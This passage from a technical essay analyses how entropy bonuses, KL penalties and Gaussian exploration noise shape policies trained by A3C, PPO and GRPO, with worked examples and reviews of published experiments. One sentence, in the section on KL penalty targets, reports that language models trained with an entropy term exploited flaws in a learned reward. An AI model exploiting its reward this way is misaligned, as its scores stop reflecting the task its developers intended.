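O'Donoghue and colleagues used the formula to estimate action values from a policy during training, and improved those estimates with Q-learning on stored experience. Their combined algorithm scored higher than both A3C and Q-learning on the full suite of Atari games. This is some evidence that the probabilities contained usable information about values, although the stored experience may account for part of the gain. They also warn that the formula is unlikely to hold exactly for a neural network. Training can then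 stop while the log-probabilities still have errors that no small change in the parameters would reduce.

### Two corridors and eight exits

Suppose a robot stands at a junction of two corridors, and rewards are not discounted. The left corridor leads to a room with four exits, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the other three give 0. The right corridor leads to a room with four exits that all give a reward of 1. The temperature is 0.1.

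We can find the bonus's fixed point by working backwards. In the left room the values are the rewards, so the rewarded exit has probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+3)$, or 0.99986. In the right room each exit has probability 0.25. The ordinary values of the left and right corridors are therefore 0.99986 and 1. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives a log-ratio of 0.0014, so the robot goes right with probability 0.50.

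For the soft-optimal policy, the left room has value $0.1\log(e^{10}+3) \approx 1.000$ and the right room has value $0.1\log(4e^{10}) \approx 1.139$. The log-ratio is 1.386, so the robot goes right with probability 0.80. Counting complete paths gives the same result. In a problem without chance events, the soft-optimal policy gives each path a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward}/\tau)$, so the five rewarded paths get about 0.2 each, and four of them start on the right. The entropy bonus instead gives the one rewarded path on the left about 0.50 and each path on the right 0.125.

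Suppose an observer sees the even split and assumes that the robot is soft-optimal at a temperature of 0.1. Under that assumption, an even split implies equal soft values. But from the choices inside the rooms and the known rewards, the observer calculates soft values of 1.000 and 1.139. To explain the split, the observer must wrongly infer a reward of about 0.139 for taking the left corridor.

At the bonus's fixed point, this error is always the temperature times the difference in future entropy, here 0.1 times $\log 4$, so it can grow with the length of the task. If the right corridor led through ten rooms in a row, each with four equally good exits, the observer would attribute a reward of 1.39 to the left corridor, more than the robot can earn in the whole task.

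The table shows the probability of going right at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Boltzmann-rational | Fixed point of the bonus | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

At higher temperatures the bonus favours the right corridor, but only because the robot often picks a worthless exit on the left. Lowering the temperature doesn't make the bonus match soft optimality. As the temperature goes to zero, the soft-optimal probability tends to four-fifths, while the probability under the bonus tends to one-half. The invented reward does get smaller, falling to 0.014 at a temperature of 0.01.

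An observer who knows that training used an entropy bonus can avoid the error by multiplying the log-ratio by 0.1 and reading the result, 0.00014, as a gap in ordinary values. In this respect, a policy trained with the bonus is easier to interpret than a soft-optimal one, because its log-probabilities reflect reward without later entropy mixed in.

### Whether training reaches the fixed point

With a single state, training quickly approaches the soft-optimal policy unless the temperature $\tau$ is low. Each natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ with an entropy term multiplies the log-ratio of two actions by $1-\eta\tau$ and adds $\eta$ times their reward difference. The influence of the starting policy shrinks geometrically, and the log-ratio converges to the reward difference divided by $\tau$. In the three-action problem that started from probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, an entropy term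 with a temperature of 0.2 would bring the first log-ratio to 0.95 after forty steps, close to its limit of 1. An observer would then infer a reward gap of 0.19, compared with a true gap of 0.2 and the 0.10 inferred after training on reward alone. With a temperature of 0.01 and a step size of 0.5, the starting policy's influence takes about 138 steps to halve.

With several states there is less assurance. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, compare A3C with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, which limits the KL divergence between successive policies. If each update is solved exactly, the two algorithms differ in one factor:

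$$\text{TRPO: } \pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k\, e^{\eta A^{\pi_k}} \qquad\qquad \text{A3C: } \pi_{k+1} \propto e^{\eta_k A^{\pi_k}}$$

The TRPO update is the same multiplicative update as the natural gradient's, which keeps a running total of past advantages. Neu and colleagues show that it is identical to MDP-E, a 2009 algorithm whose known guarantees imply convergence to the optimal policy. That policy is optimal for reward alone, so exact TRPO removes randomness except where actions tie.

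The A3C update computes each policy from the latest advantages alone, not from a running total, and the advantages change with every policy. Neu and colleagues know of no proof that this converges and believe that it does not. The objective isn't concave, so training can stop at a bad local optimum. It also changes between iterations, so gradient steps may never converge. Neu and colleagues add that O'Donoghue and colleagues derive what a fixed point must look like but don't prove that one exists. In a finite problem with discounting, a fixed point does exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the map from a policy to the softmax of its advantages is continuous. But there may be several fixed points, and training may circle around them.

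This can't happen in the corridor problem, because the first exact A3C update sets the right probabilities in both rooms, whatever the robot did before, and the second sets them at the junction. The same holds for any task in which the robot can never return to a state, though it takes as many updates as the task has steps. The worry applies to tasks with loops, where each state's value depends on the others.

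Neu and colleagues also ran a test in a grid world with loops. Moves succeeded 90% of the time, and three goals gave rewards of 5, 50 and 200, with the largest farthest away. They compared the A3C-style objective with a corrected version that is guaranteed to converge, lowering the temperature in proportion to $1/k$ in both, where $k$ is the iteration. Over 20 runs per setting, the two performed very similarly, and slightly better than TRPO and its relatives. A method with a constant temperature and a fixed uniform reference policy never found the best route. The A3C-style objective's theoretical defect had no visible effect on reward, but the test measured only reward, and both versions favor nearly deterministic policies as the temperature falls to zero.

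Tang and Agrawal compare the bonus with the maximum-entropy objective. Both lead to softmax policies, but they use different operators to compute a state's value. The bonus uses the Boltzmann operator, an average of the action values weighted by their softmax probabilities. The maximum-entropy objective uses the mellowmax operator, $\tau$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(Q/\tau)$. For the left room at a temperature of 0.1, the ordinary maximum is 1, the Boltzmann average is 0.9999 and the mellowmax is 0.861. For the right room, all three are 1. Tang and Agrawal call the bonus greedier than the maximum-entropy objective because the Boltzmann average lies between the mellowmax and the ordinary maximum.

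They also prove that the bonus maximizes a lower bound on the maximum-entropy objective when successive policies are close. If the KL divergence between them is at most $\alpha$, the shortfall is at most $\tau\gamma\sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest entropy in any state. The guarantee is weak at common discount factors. With finitely many actions, the two objectives never differ by more than $\tau\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound adds information only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.0001. The bound also applies to only one update at a time, so the sequence of updates can still converge to a different policy, as it does at the junction.

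### Normalized advantages and annealed coefficients

Reading values from the policy at the fixed point requires knowing the temperature. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the balance between bonus and reward depends on the reward scale as well as the coefficient. Many PPO implementations remove the dependence on scale by subtracting the mean of the advantages in each batch and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$. The fixed-point condition then becomes $\log\pi = A^\pi/(c_2\sigma) - H$, so the effective temperature is $c_2\sigma$, and $\sigma$ changes as the policy changes.

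Consider one state with two actions that pay 1 and 0 without noise. If the better action has probability $p$, then $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a coefficient of 0.01, the effective temperature is 0.005 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.99$. As the policy improves, the temperature falls, which pushes the policy further in the same direction. A fixed point would have to satisfy

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{c_2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

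and this equation has no solution for any coefficient below about 1.5. A coefficient of 0.5 would hold the policy at $p = 0.88$ without normalization, but with normalization $p$ goes all the way to 1. In practice, noise in the returns keeps $\sigma$ above zero, and a batch mixes many states. The temperature then depends partly on how noisy the returns are. It can also rise, for instance when an agent discovers a much larger reward and the spread of advantages widens. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group has a similar effect for each prompt separately.

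Annealing lowers the coefficient on a schedule, often to zero. As the coefficient falls, the fixed point moves towards a deterministic policy, and the actual policy lags behind it. Suppose a one-state policy has settled at a coefficient of 0.1, and the coefficient then falls linearly to zero over 100 natural-gradient steps of size 0.5. At the end, the log-ratios correspond to a temperature of 0.036, although the coefficient is zero. If the decline takes 1,000 steps, they correspond to a temperature of 0.011. The policy is still an exact softmax of the rewards in both cases, but working out its temperature requires knowing the whole schedule. With several states, the log-ratios also include advantages from earlier policies, as they do without a bonus.

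### Entropy inside the return

Policy gradients can still have the soft-optimal policy as their fixed point if the return includes the policy's entropy at later states, because the advantages then include it too. Schulman and colleagues show that such a policy gradient is equivalent to soft Q-learning, which learns soft values by regression.

The calculation is short for a single state. Write the action values in terms of the policy, $Q_\theta(a) = V_\theta + \tau\log\pi_\theta(a)$, and take the gradient of the squared error $\frac12(Q_\theta(a) - r)^2$ with actions drawn from $\pi_\theta$:

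$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau\nabla\log\pi_\theta + \nabla V_\theta)(V_\theta + \tau\log\pi_\theta - r)\big]$$

The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, so its product with $V_\theta$ disappears. What remains is

$$-\tau\,\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}[r] + \tau H\big) + \big(V_\theta - \mathbb{E}[r] - \tau H\big)\nabla V_\theta$$

The first term is $\tau$ times the policy gradient of the entropy-augmented reward, and the second fits the state value. With many steps, a return that includes future entropy replaces the reward $r$, and the rest of the argument still holds.

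The equivalence holds for average gradients when the value error has a weight of $1/\tau$ relative to the policy term, which is 100 at the usual coefficient of $\tau = 0.01$. Schulman and colleagues, who normally used a weight of 0.5, found that this larger weight made training unstable and rescaled the gradients to compensate.

Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove the matching convergence result in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. With exact soft values and a softmax table, natural policy gradient converges geometrically to the soft-optimal policy for any number of states. The steps needed for a given accuracy are proportional to $1/(\eta\tau)$. If the soft values contain errors, the policy converges at the same rate until its remaining error reaches a floor proportional to the largest of them. So with a small change, an idealized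 relative of PPO does have log-probabilities that reveal soft values.

On Atari, Schulman and colleagues made this change to a synchronous version of A3C with a temperature of 0.01. Performance over 320 million frames was the same or possibly better, although they had tuned the settings for the ordinary bonus. According to *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Choe and Kim (2024) estimated separate advantages for reward and entropy, and matched or improved on PPO with an ordinary bonus in simulated robotics tasks. These comparisons are of scores, which are a poor guide to probabilities. In the corridor problem, the two policies earn almost the same reward, but their probabilities at the junction differ by 0.30.

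Including entropy in the return also has the side effect of rewarding longer episodes, because each additional random choice adds to the total. In the Atari experiments with Q-learning, Schulman and colleagues compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy. The two differ only by a constant per step, but that constant changed the results substantially.

### The target of a KL penalty

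Length is a worse problem in language models, where any response can go on for another sentence. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, added entropy to the reward when training models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries people would prefer. They divided the entropy term by the response's length to stop the models from padding. This makes the temperature depend on length, so the optimum is no longer a softmax with one temperature. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, every model exploited flaws in the learned reward, whatever the entropy coefficient. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained well, but it did equally well with no entropy term. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at $10^{-6}$. Çağatan and Akgün used only one seed per setting, but the result is plausible, since maximum entropy favours a uniform distribution over all strings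 and most strings are gibberish.

Researchers have also tried plain entropy bonuses on reasoning models, but the usual regularizer there is a KL penalty against a reference model. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The calculation that gave the soft-optimal policy carries over, with the reference model in place of a uniform policy. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, the objective falls short of $\beta\log Z$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The log-probability of a response relative to the reference model is its reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt.

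If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this has two consequences that we can check on a trained model. The odds of a correct answer should rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers should also stay the same as in the reference model, because their rewards are equal. If one correct answer was three times as likely as another before training, it should still be three times as likely afterwards, and any other ratio shows that training has not reached the target.

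By the same formula, the target multiplies a token's probability by the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ after that token, divided by the same average before it. When $\beta$ is small, this factor is nearly the ratio of the reference model's success rates after and before the token. If the reference model reaches a correct answer 80% of the time after one token and 20% of the time after another, the target multiplies the first token's probability relative to the second by four. A model at the target succeeds almost every time after either token, so sampling its own completions would show no difference in ordinary value. The corridor problem works the same way when the reference policy chooses exits at random. Three of the four exits on the left fail and none on the right do, so the right corridor becomes four times as likely as the left.

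### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

The target assumes that training follows the gradient of this objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examined whether it does. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, the simplest estimate is $-\log\rho$, called K1. Another estimate, $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, called K3, has lower variance. Both are correct on average. But the gradient of an average over samples has two parts. One comes from the change in the estimate itself, and a penalty in the loss captures only this part. The other comes from the change in which responses the model samples, and a penalty in the reward captures only that part.

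For K1 the first part averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. PPO, as used in training on human feedback, does this. Each token's penalty is part of the return, so the model is penalized for choosing words that lead to large departures from the reference model later. Putting K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average.

GRPO places K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient is that of the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at each token, although the intended penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the whole response. We can work out where this leads in the same way as for the entropy bonus. For a table of logits, and leaving aside GRPO's normalizations, the gradient vanishes when $\pi A^\pi + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi) = 0$, or

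$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}{1 - A^\pi(s,a)/\beta}$$

As with the bonus, the advantages are the policy's ordinary ones. Inverse probabilities are linear in these advantages, with no exponential, as they were under the plain policy gradient from a uniform start. The table compares the two targets for a single-token answer that the reference model gets right 10% of the time, using the four coefficients that Shah and colleagues tested.

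| $\beta$ | Correct, K1 in the reward | Correct, K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |
| 0.05 | all but 2 in 100 million | 96% |

By this calculation, GRPO's penalty should restrain the model more than the intended one at small coefficients. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports the opposite: with K3 in the loss, the penalty "barely regularizes". Sampling can account for the difference. In the K3 gradient, a sampled token has a weight of $1 - \rho$, which never exceeds 1. For a token that training has made 1,000 times as likely, the weight is 0.999, whereas K1 in the reward would give 6.9. Most of the restraint has to come from tokens whose probability has fallen almost to zero, which have very large negative weights but rarely appear in a batch.

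A third estimate, K2, is half the square of $\log\rho$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K2 in the loss has the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. *What Broke & Why* treats K2 in the loss as equivalent to K1 in the reward, but they are exactly equivalent only for a single token or when K2 squares the log-ratio of the whole response, as in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). A sum of squared per-token log-ratios leaves out each token's effect on later penalties, so it is the counterpart of the entropy bonus.

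Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. K1 in the loss was often unstable, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* shows the same failure in diffusion language models, with the KL estimate falling below zero and the gradients growing out of control. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, and K1 in the reward gave better models. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, but 16% and 4% for Llama. *What Broke & Why* recommends K1 in the reward because of its large advantage on unfamiliar tasks, a reason that fits the Qwen results much better than the Llama results.

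These accuracies show that the correct gradient helps, but not that the models reached the target. Higher coefficients also lowered accuracy, as expected from the target, but any penalty for leaving the reference model would do the same. Large systems often train on responses from a slightly older version of the model. Shah and colleagues note that all four combinations are then biased, although the same two remained stable in their tests.

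### Mode collapse

Models trained with a KL penalty often lose variety, and researchers disagree about whether the target causes this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every action that the reference model allows, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it gives no useful lower bound on those probabilities. In the example above, a wrong answer has a probability of about two in 100 million when the coefficient is 0.05.

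*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected return, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *SAGE* (2026) argues that because the target multiplies the reference probabilities, it sharpens the reference model's modes and suppresses unusual answers. This is only partly right for equally correct answers, because the target leaves rare ones rare but doesn't make them rarer relative to common ones.

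The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "mode-seeking" for the tendency of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ to let a policy settle on one peak of the target and ignore others. This tendency matters when the network can't represent the target or training stops early. Calling the penalty "mode-seeking" doesn't help when the policy can represent the target exactly, because the divergence is then zero only if the policy matches the whole target.

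*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) offers the best argument that the target itself can be narrow. It groups responses into strategies, such as different ways of solving a problem, and gives each strategy a single reward $R$. A strategy's optimal share is proportional to its share in the reference model times $\exp(R/\beta)$. Suppose the reward is the success rate, and one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and has a reference share of 5%, while another succeeds 80% of the time and has the remaining 95%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the first strategy's optimal share is 99.9%.

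The target for individual responses instead favours correct responses within each strategy, so a strategy's share grows only in proportion to its success rate in the reference model, and the first strategy rises from 5% to 5.6%. The right calculation depends on what the model can learn. If it can learn to avoid the mistakes within each strategy, the optimal policy uses both strategies, and a collapse onto one of them means that training missed the target. The collapse is optimal under the same objective and coefficient if the model can only choose between strategies.

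## Simulated robots: one noise level for every state

A simulated robot's action is usually a list of continuous numbers, such as the torque at each joint. The policy can't store a logit for every possible torque, so it draws the action from a Gaussian distribution. A neural network calculates the mean from the state. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The usual PPO policy learns one $\sigma$ per joint and uses it in every state, so it can't act more precisely in some states than in others.

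In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues mention only a Gaussian mean "with variable standard deviations" and refer to TRPO for the details. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) specifies a diagonal covariance matrix that is "independent of the state", with a separate set of parameters for the log standard deviations. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues likewise read the PPO paper as using a learnable $\sigma$ that is the same for each state. According to *Boosting Trust Region Policy Optimization by Normalizing Flows Policy* (2018), the default policy in OpenAI's Baselines code also shares each standard deviation across all states.

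Sometimes $\sigma$ follows a fixed schedule instead of being learned. When training humanoids to run in the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues lowered $\log\sigma$ from −0.7 to −1.6, which takes $\sigma$ from 0.50 to 0.20. This schedule cuts the variance sixfold whatever the rewards are, so an observer who assumed a constant temperature would conclude that the same mistake now reduced reward by six times as much.

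With continuous actions, probabilities become densities, and the Gaussian for each joint has entropy $\log\sigma$ plus a constant. This entropy falls towards minus infinity as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

### A quadratic value function

Suppose that a robot arm makes one movement, described by a single number $a$, and that its value falls off quadratically around the best action $a^*(s)$:

$$Q(s,a) = Q^*(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}k(s)\,\big(a-a^*(s)\big)^2$$

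The constant $k(s)$ measures how much errors reduce value in state $s$. Dividing by the temperature and taking the exponential gives the soft-optimal policy, which is also a Gaussian, centred on $a^*(s)$ with variance $\tau/k(s)$. Its noise is therefore smaller in states where errors reduce value more.

Now let the policy share one $\sigma$ across states and add an entropy bonus with coefficient $c$. If the mean is $m(s)$, the expected loss from missing the best action is $\frac12 k(s)\big[(m(s)-a^*(s))^2 + \sigma^2\big]$. Averaged over the states that the robot visits, the gradient for $\log\sigma$ is

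$$c - \bar k\,\sigma^2$$

where $\bar k$ is the average of $k(s)$. Each mean settles at the best action for its state, and the variance settles at $c/\bar k$. This is the fixed point of the entropy bonus again, but with only one variance to fit every state.

Suppose the arm spends half its time moving through open space, where $k$ is 1, and half next to a cup, where $k$ is 9. The average $k$ is 5, so with a coefficient of 0.1 the shared variance is 0.02. An observer who assumes a temperature of 0.1 would infer the following.

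| | Open space | Next to the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Shared standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| True cost of an error of 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Inferred cost of an error of 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Within each state the policy is exactly a softmax, because the log-density and the value are both quadratic around the same point. But the fitted temperature, $\sigma^2 k(s)$, is 0.02 in open space and 0.18 next to the cup. The observer learns the best action in every state and how much errors reduce the value on average, but not which states they reduce it most in.

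The inferred cost also depends on where the arm spends its time. If it spent 90% of its time in open space, $\bar k$ would be 1.8 and the inferred cost of the same error next to the cup would fall from 0.10 to 0.036, even though the cup would be just as easy to knock over.

Comparisons between joints work better because the observer doesn't need to know $c$. Each joint has its own variance $\sigma^2$, which settles at $c$ divided by that joint's average $k$. If the knee's variance is a quarter of the ankle's, an error of the same size lowers the action value four times as much at the knee, on average. In tasks with many steps, $k$ is the curvature of the policy's own action values, which include the effects of its later noise.

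### Noise without an entropy bonus

Without a bonus, only the second term of the gradient remains, so the best value of $\sigma$ is zero, as *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) notes. Under gradient ascent with small steps, $\log\sigma$ changes at the rate $-\bar k\sigma^2$. The variance therefore changes at the rate $-2\bar k\sigma^4$, and its inverse grows at the constant rate $2\bar k$. Starting from $\sigma_0$,

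$$\sigma^2(t) = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{1+2\bar k\,\sigma_0^2\,t}$$

where $t$ is the total of the step sizes. For large $t$ this is about $1/(2\bar k t)$, so the starting noise stops mattering but the training time doesn't. With $\bar k = 5$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the standard deviation is 0.10 at $t = 10$ and 0.03 at $t = 100$. Using a temperature of 0.1, an observer would estimate the average cost constant at 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

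The natural gradient halves the rate, so the inverse variance is $1/\sigma_0^2 + \bar k t$. With a single state, the resulting variance equals that of the best policy under a KL penalty towards the starting Gaussian with temperature $1/t$, as in the three-action problem. Under either gradient, the ratio between two joints' variances approaches the inverse ratio of their values of $\bar k$, so the comparison between joints still holds without an entropy bonus.

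Two common features of PPO implementations speed up the decline. The first is advantage normalization. With one state, one joint, no noise in the rewards and the mean at its best value, the standard deviation of the advantages is $k\sigma^2/\sqrt2$. Dividing by it makes the gradient for $\log\sigma$ a constant $-\sqrt2$, so $\sigma$ falls exponentially, and no entropy coefficient below 1.4 can stop it. With several joints, normalization rescales all their gradients equally, so their relative sizes don't change.

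The second is Adam, the optimizer that Schulman and colleagues used. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so $\log\sigma$ can keep falling at a similar pace however small $k\sigma^2$ becomes. At their step size of 0.0003, about 7,700 updates in the same direction reduce $\sigma$ tenfold, and a run of a million time steps makes about 156,000 updates. Because Adam rescales each parameter separately, joints with very different values of $k$ can lose noise at the same rate. This makes comparisons between joints unreliable unless an entropy bonus brings training to its fixed point.

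### How exploration noise behaves in PPO

The gradient for $\log\sigma$ doesn't contain the distance between the mean and the best action. A policy whose mean is still far from the best action therefore loses noise as fast as one whose mean has already reached it. *PPO-CMA* (Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues, 2018) tests PPO on a problem with no state and a two-dimensional action, where the reward is minus the squared distance from the best action. PPO's noise shrank too early and progress slowed. Clipping contributes to the slowdown. At a clip range of 0.2, it removes most of the incentive to move the mean by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation per round, so the steps get shorter as the noise shrinks.

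Their remedy borrows from CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimization method. It updates the variance before the mean, which stretches the noise in the direction of progress, and it fits the variance to several rounds of data. It also replaces the clipped loss with one that trains only on actions with positive advantages, after reflecting bad actions about the mean to turn them into good ones. On nine tasks from Roboschool, a set of simulated robots, the full method had a normalized score of 1. The score was 0.82 without the reflection, 0.71 without the older data as well, and 0.57 without the separate variance update. These scores come from a search of 31,500 training runs, but the direct evidence of premature shrinking comes from the two-dimensional problem. The remedy doesn't make values easier to read from the noise, which now reflects how steadily the mean has been moving.

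Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues set $\sigma$ by hand to isolate its effect on learning in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018). They used REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, with a mean linear in the state, and switched the noise off for evaluation. In Hopper and Walker2d, two walking tasks, policies trained with more noise ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of policies trained with $\sigma = 0.1$. The best learning rate was ten times as large at $\sigma = 1$ as at $\sigma = 0.1$. In HalfCheetah, another locomotion task, the final reward was about the same at every noise level. They conclude that noise can smooth the optimization problem, but only in some environments. They averaged over five seeds and caution against fine comparisons, but the difference between tasks is large.

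These results give engineers a reason to choose $\sigma$ for learning speed. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five locomotion tasks and found performance very sensitive to the initial standard deviation. A value of 0.5 worked best in every task except Hopper, where more noise worked better. Entropy bonuses and other regularizers helped significantly only in HalfCheetah. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that careful initialization provides enough exploration. Their default configuration, close to OpenAI's, had no entropy bonus, so its noise had no fixed point above zero apart from a floor of 0.001.

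*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) links shrinking noise to loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn something new. The paper uses Slippery Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to keep walking while the friction of the ground changes every two million time steps. Dohare et al. (2024) had found that ordinary PPO eventually fails on this task. Changing Adam's settings delayed the failure, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, prevented it.

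Grieco and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 seeds and recorded $\sigma$, which the earlier study had not reported. Reward collapsed along with $\sigma$, and the methods that prevented failure were those that kept $\sigma$ higher. Weight decay pulls $\sigma$ directly towards 1 if it also applies to $\log\sigma$. They then ran ordinary PPO without weight decay, but forced $\sigma$ to follow the path recorded under weight decay, and it performed comparably. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ also avoided the collapse, but reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods.

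Forcing $\sigma$ to follow a given path gives much better evidence of causation than the correlation does. But a test on one task is too little to support Grieco and colleagues' claim that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why the existing remedies work. A third remedy, which reinitializes little-used weights, also kept $\sigma$ high, yet its policies scored 20% lower than those from the other two when run without noise.

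They also prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the sharpest curvature of the loss at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. In a simulated arm that reaches for targets, they reset $\sigma$ every 500 rounds and measured exponents slightly above 1 for the gradient and around 2 for the curvature, as predicted. The conditions matter because in the noise-free quadratic problem, the advantages shrink like $\sigma^2$ once the mean is correct, so the gradient vanishes unless the implementation normalizes the advantages.

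In a final test, Grieco and colleagues locked one of the arm's joints after training and let the policy adapt. Resetting $\sigma$ to 1 worked much better than continuing with entropy coefficients of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. On a real arm with 50 targets, the reset policy scored 0.045 on average, while the other three scored between −0.013 and −0.009. They deployed only one training run per method, so the significance tests cover variation between targets but not between runs. Resetting also worked better in simulation, where they used 30 runs.

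### Noise that depends on the state

A network can also output a standard deviation for each state. If the network is flexible enough and is trained with an entropy bonus, the variance in state $s$ settles at $c/k(s)$. For a single decision with quadratic values, this is the soft-optimal policy, and an observer can tell from the noise where errors matter most. In the cup example, the observer would correctly infer how much errors matter in both cases.

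Without a bonus, the improvement is smaller. If each state has its own $\sigma$, the plain gradient gives a variance of about $1/(2w(s)k(s)t)$, where $w(s)$ is the share of time spent in the state. The apparent temperature is therefore inversely proportional to $w(s)$. An arm that spends 90% of its time in open space and 10% next to the cup would have an apparent temperature nine times as high next to the cup. The natural gradient removes this dependence on visits, but the temperature still depends on training time, since it is $1/t$ in every state.

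State-dependent noise can shrink prematurely too, as it did in the PPO policy that Hämäläinen and colleagues compared with their own method. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no clear performance benefit from learning $\sigma$ for each state.

Recent robotics papers still differ on whether the noise level should depend on the state. *InsertAnything* (2026), which trains robots to insert parts precisely, keeps $\sigma$ independent of the state so that fluctuations in the measured contact force don't change the amount of exploration. *SCRIPT* (2026), on humanoid control, uses a network that sets the noise from the recent history of states, but confines it to a fixed range so that it neither collapses nor grows without limit during PPO updates. When the noise reaches either end of that range, it reflects the engineers' limit rather than how much errors reduce the reward.

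Learned noise doesn't have to keep shrinking. *Reinforcement learning with experience replay and adaptation of action dispersion* (2022) tests an actor-critic method that, unlike PPO, reuses old experience. In four environments, the method's average $\log\sigma$ ended close to −1.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.30) regardless of its starting value. However, a stable noise level isn't necessarily soft-optimal.

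The Gaussian shape also limits what we can learn from the noise. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the soft-optimal density has two peaks. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it either covers one side or spreads across both with its peak on the obstacle. Either way, its log-density implies a single best action. The usual diagonal covariance also treats the noise at each joint as independent, so it can't represent how one joint could cancel an error at another.

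Clipping actions creates a further mismatch. Many environments accept only actions between −1 and 1, and the usual implementation clips anything outside that range. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this affects about a third of all draws. Draws of 1 and 1.5 produce the same movement and have the same value, but their log-densities differ by 0.625.

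## Entropy collapse in reasoning models trained without countermeasures

A language model calculates a new distribution for every token, so its entropy can be almost zero at one position and high at the next, whereas a robot policy with one learned $\sigma$ has the same entropy in every state. During RLVR, the average entropy over positions often falls steeply at first and then keeps declining towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In a run logged in *What Broke & Why*, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as a model learned to use a search tool. *PAEC* (2026) shows entropy falling to a very low level under GRPO, and dropping rapidly at the start even with the three remedies it tests.

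Maximizing reward doesn't require entropy to collapse. If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that spreads its probability over a thousand correct responses gets the same reward as one that always writes the same correct response. The model only has to eliminate wrong responses, and the updates determine how much variety remains among the correct ones.

### Eleven models and one curve

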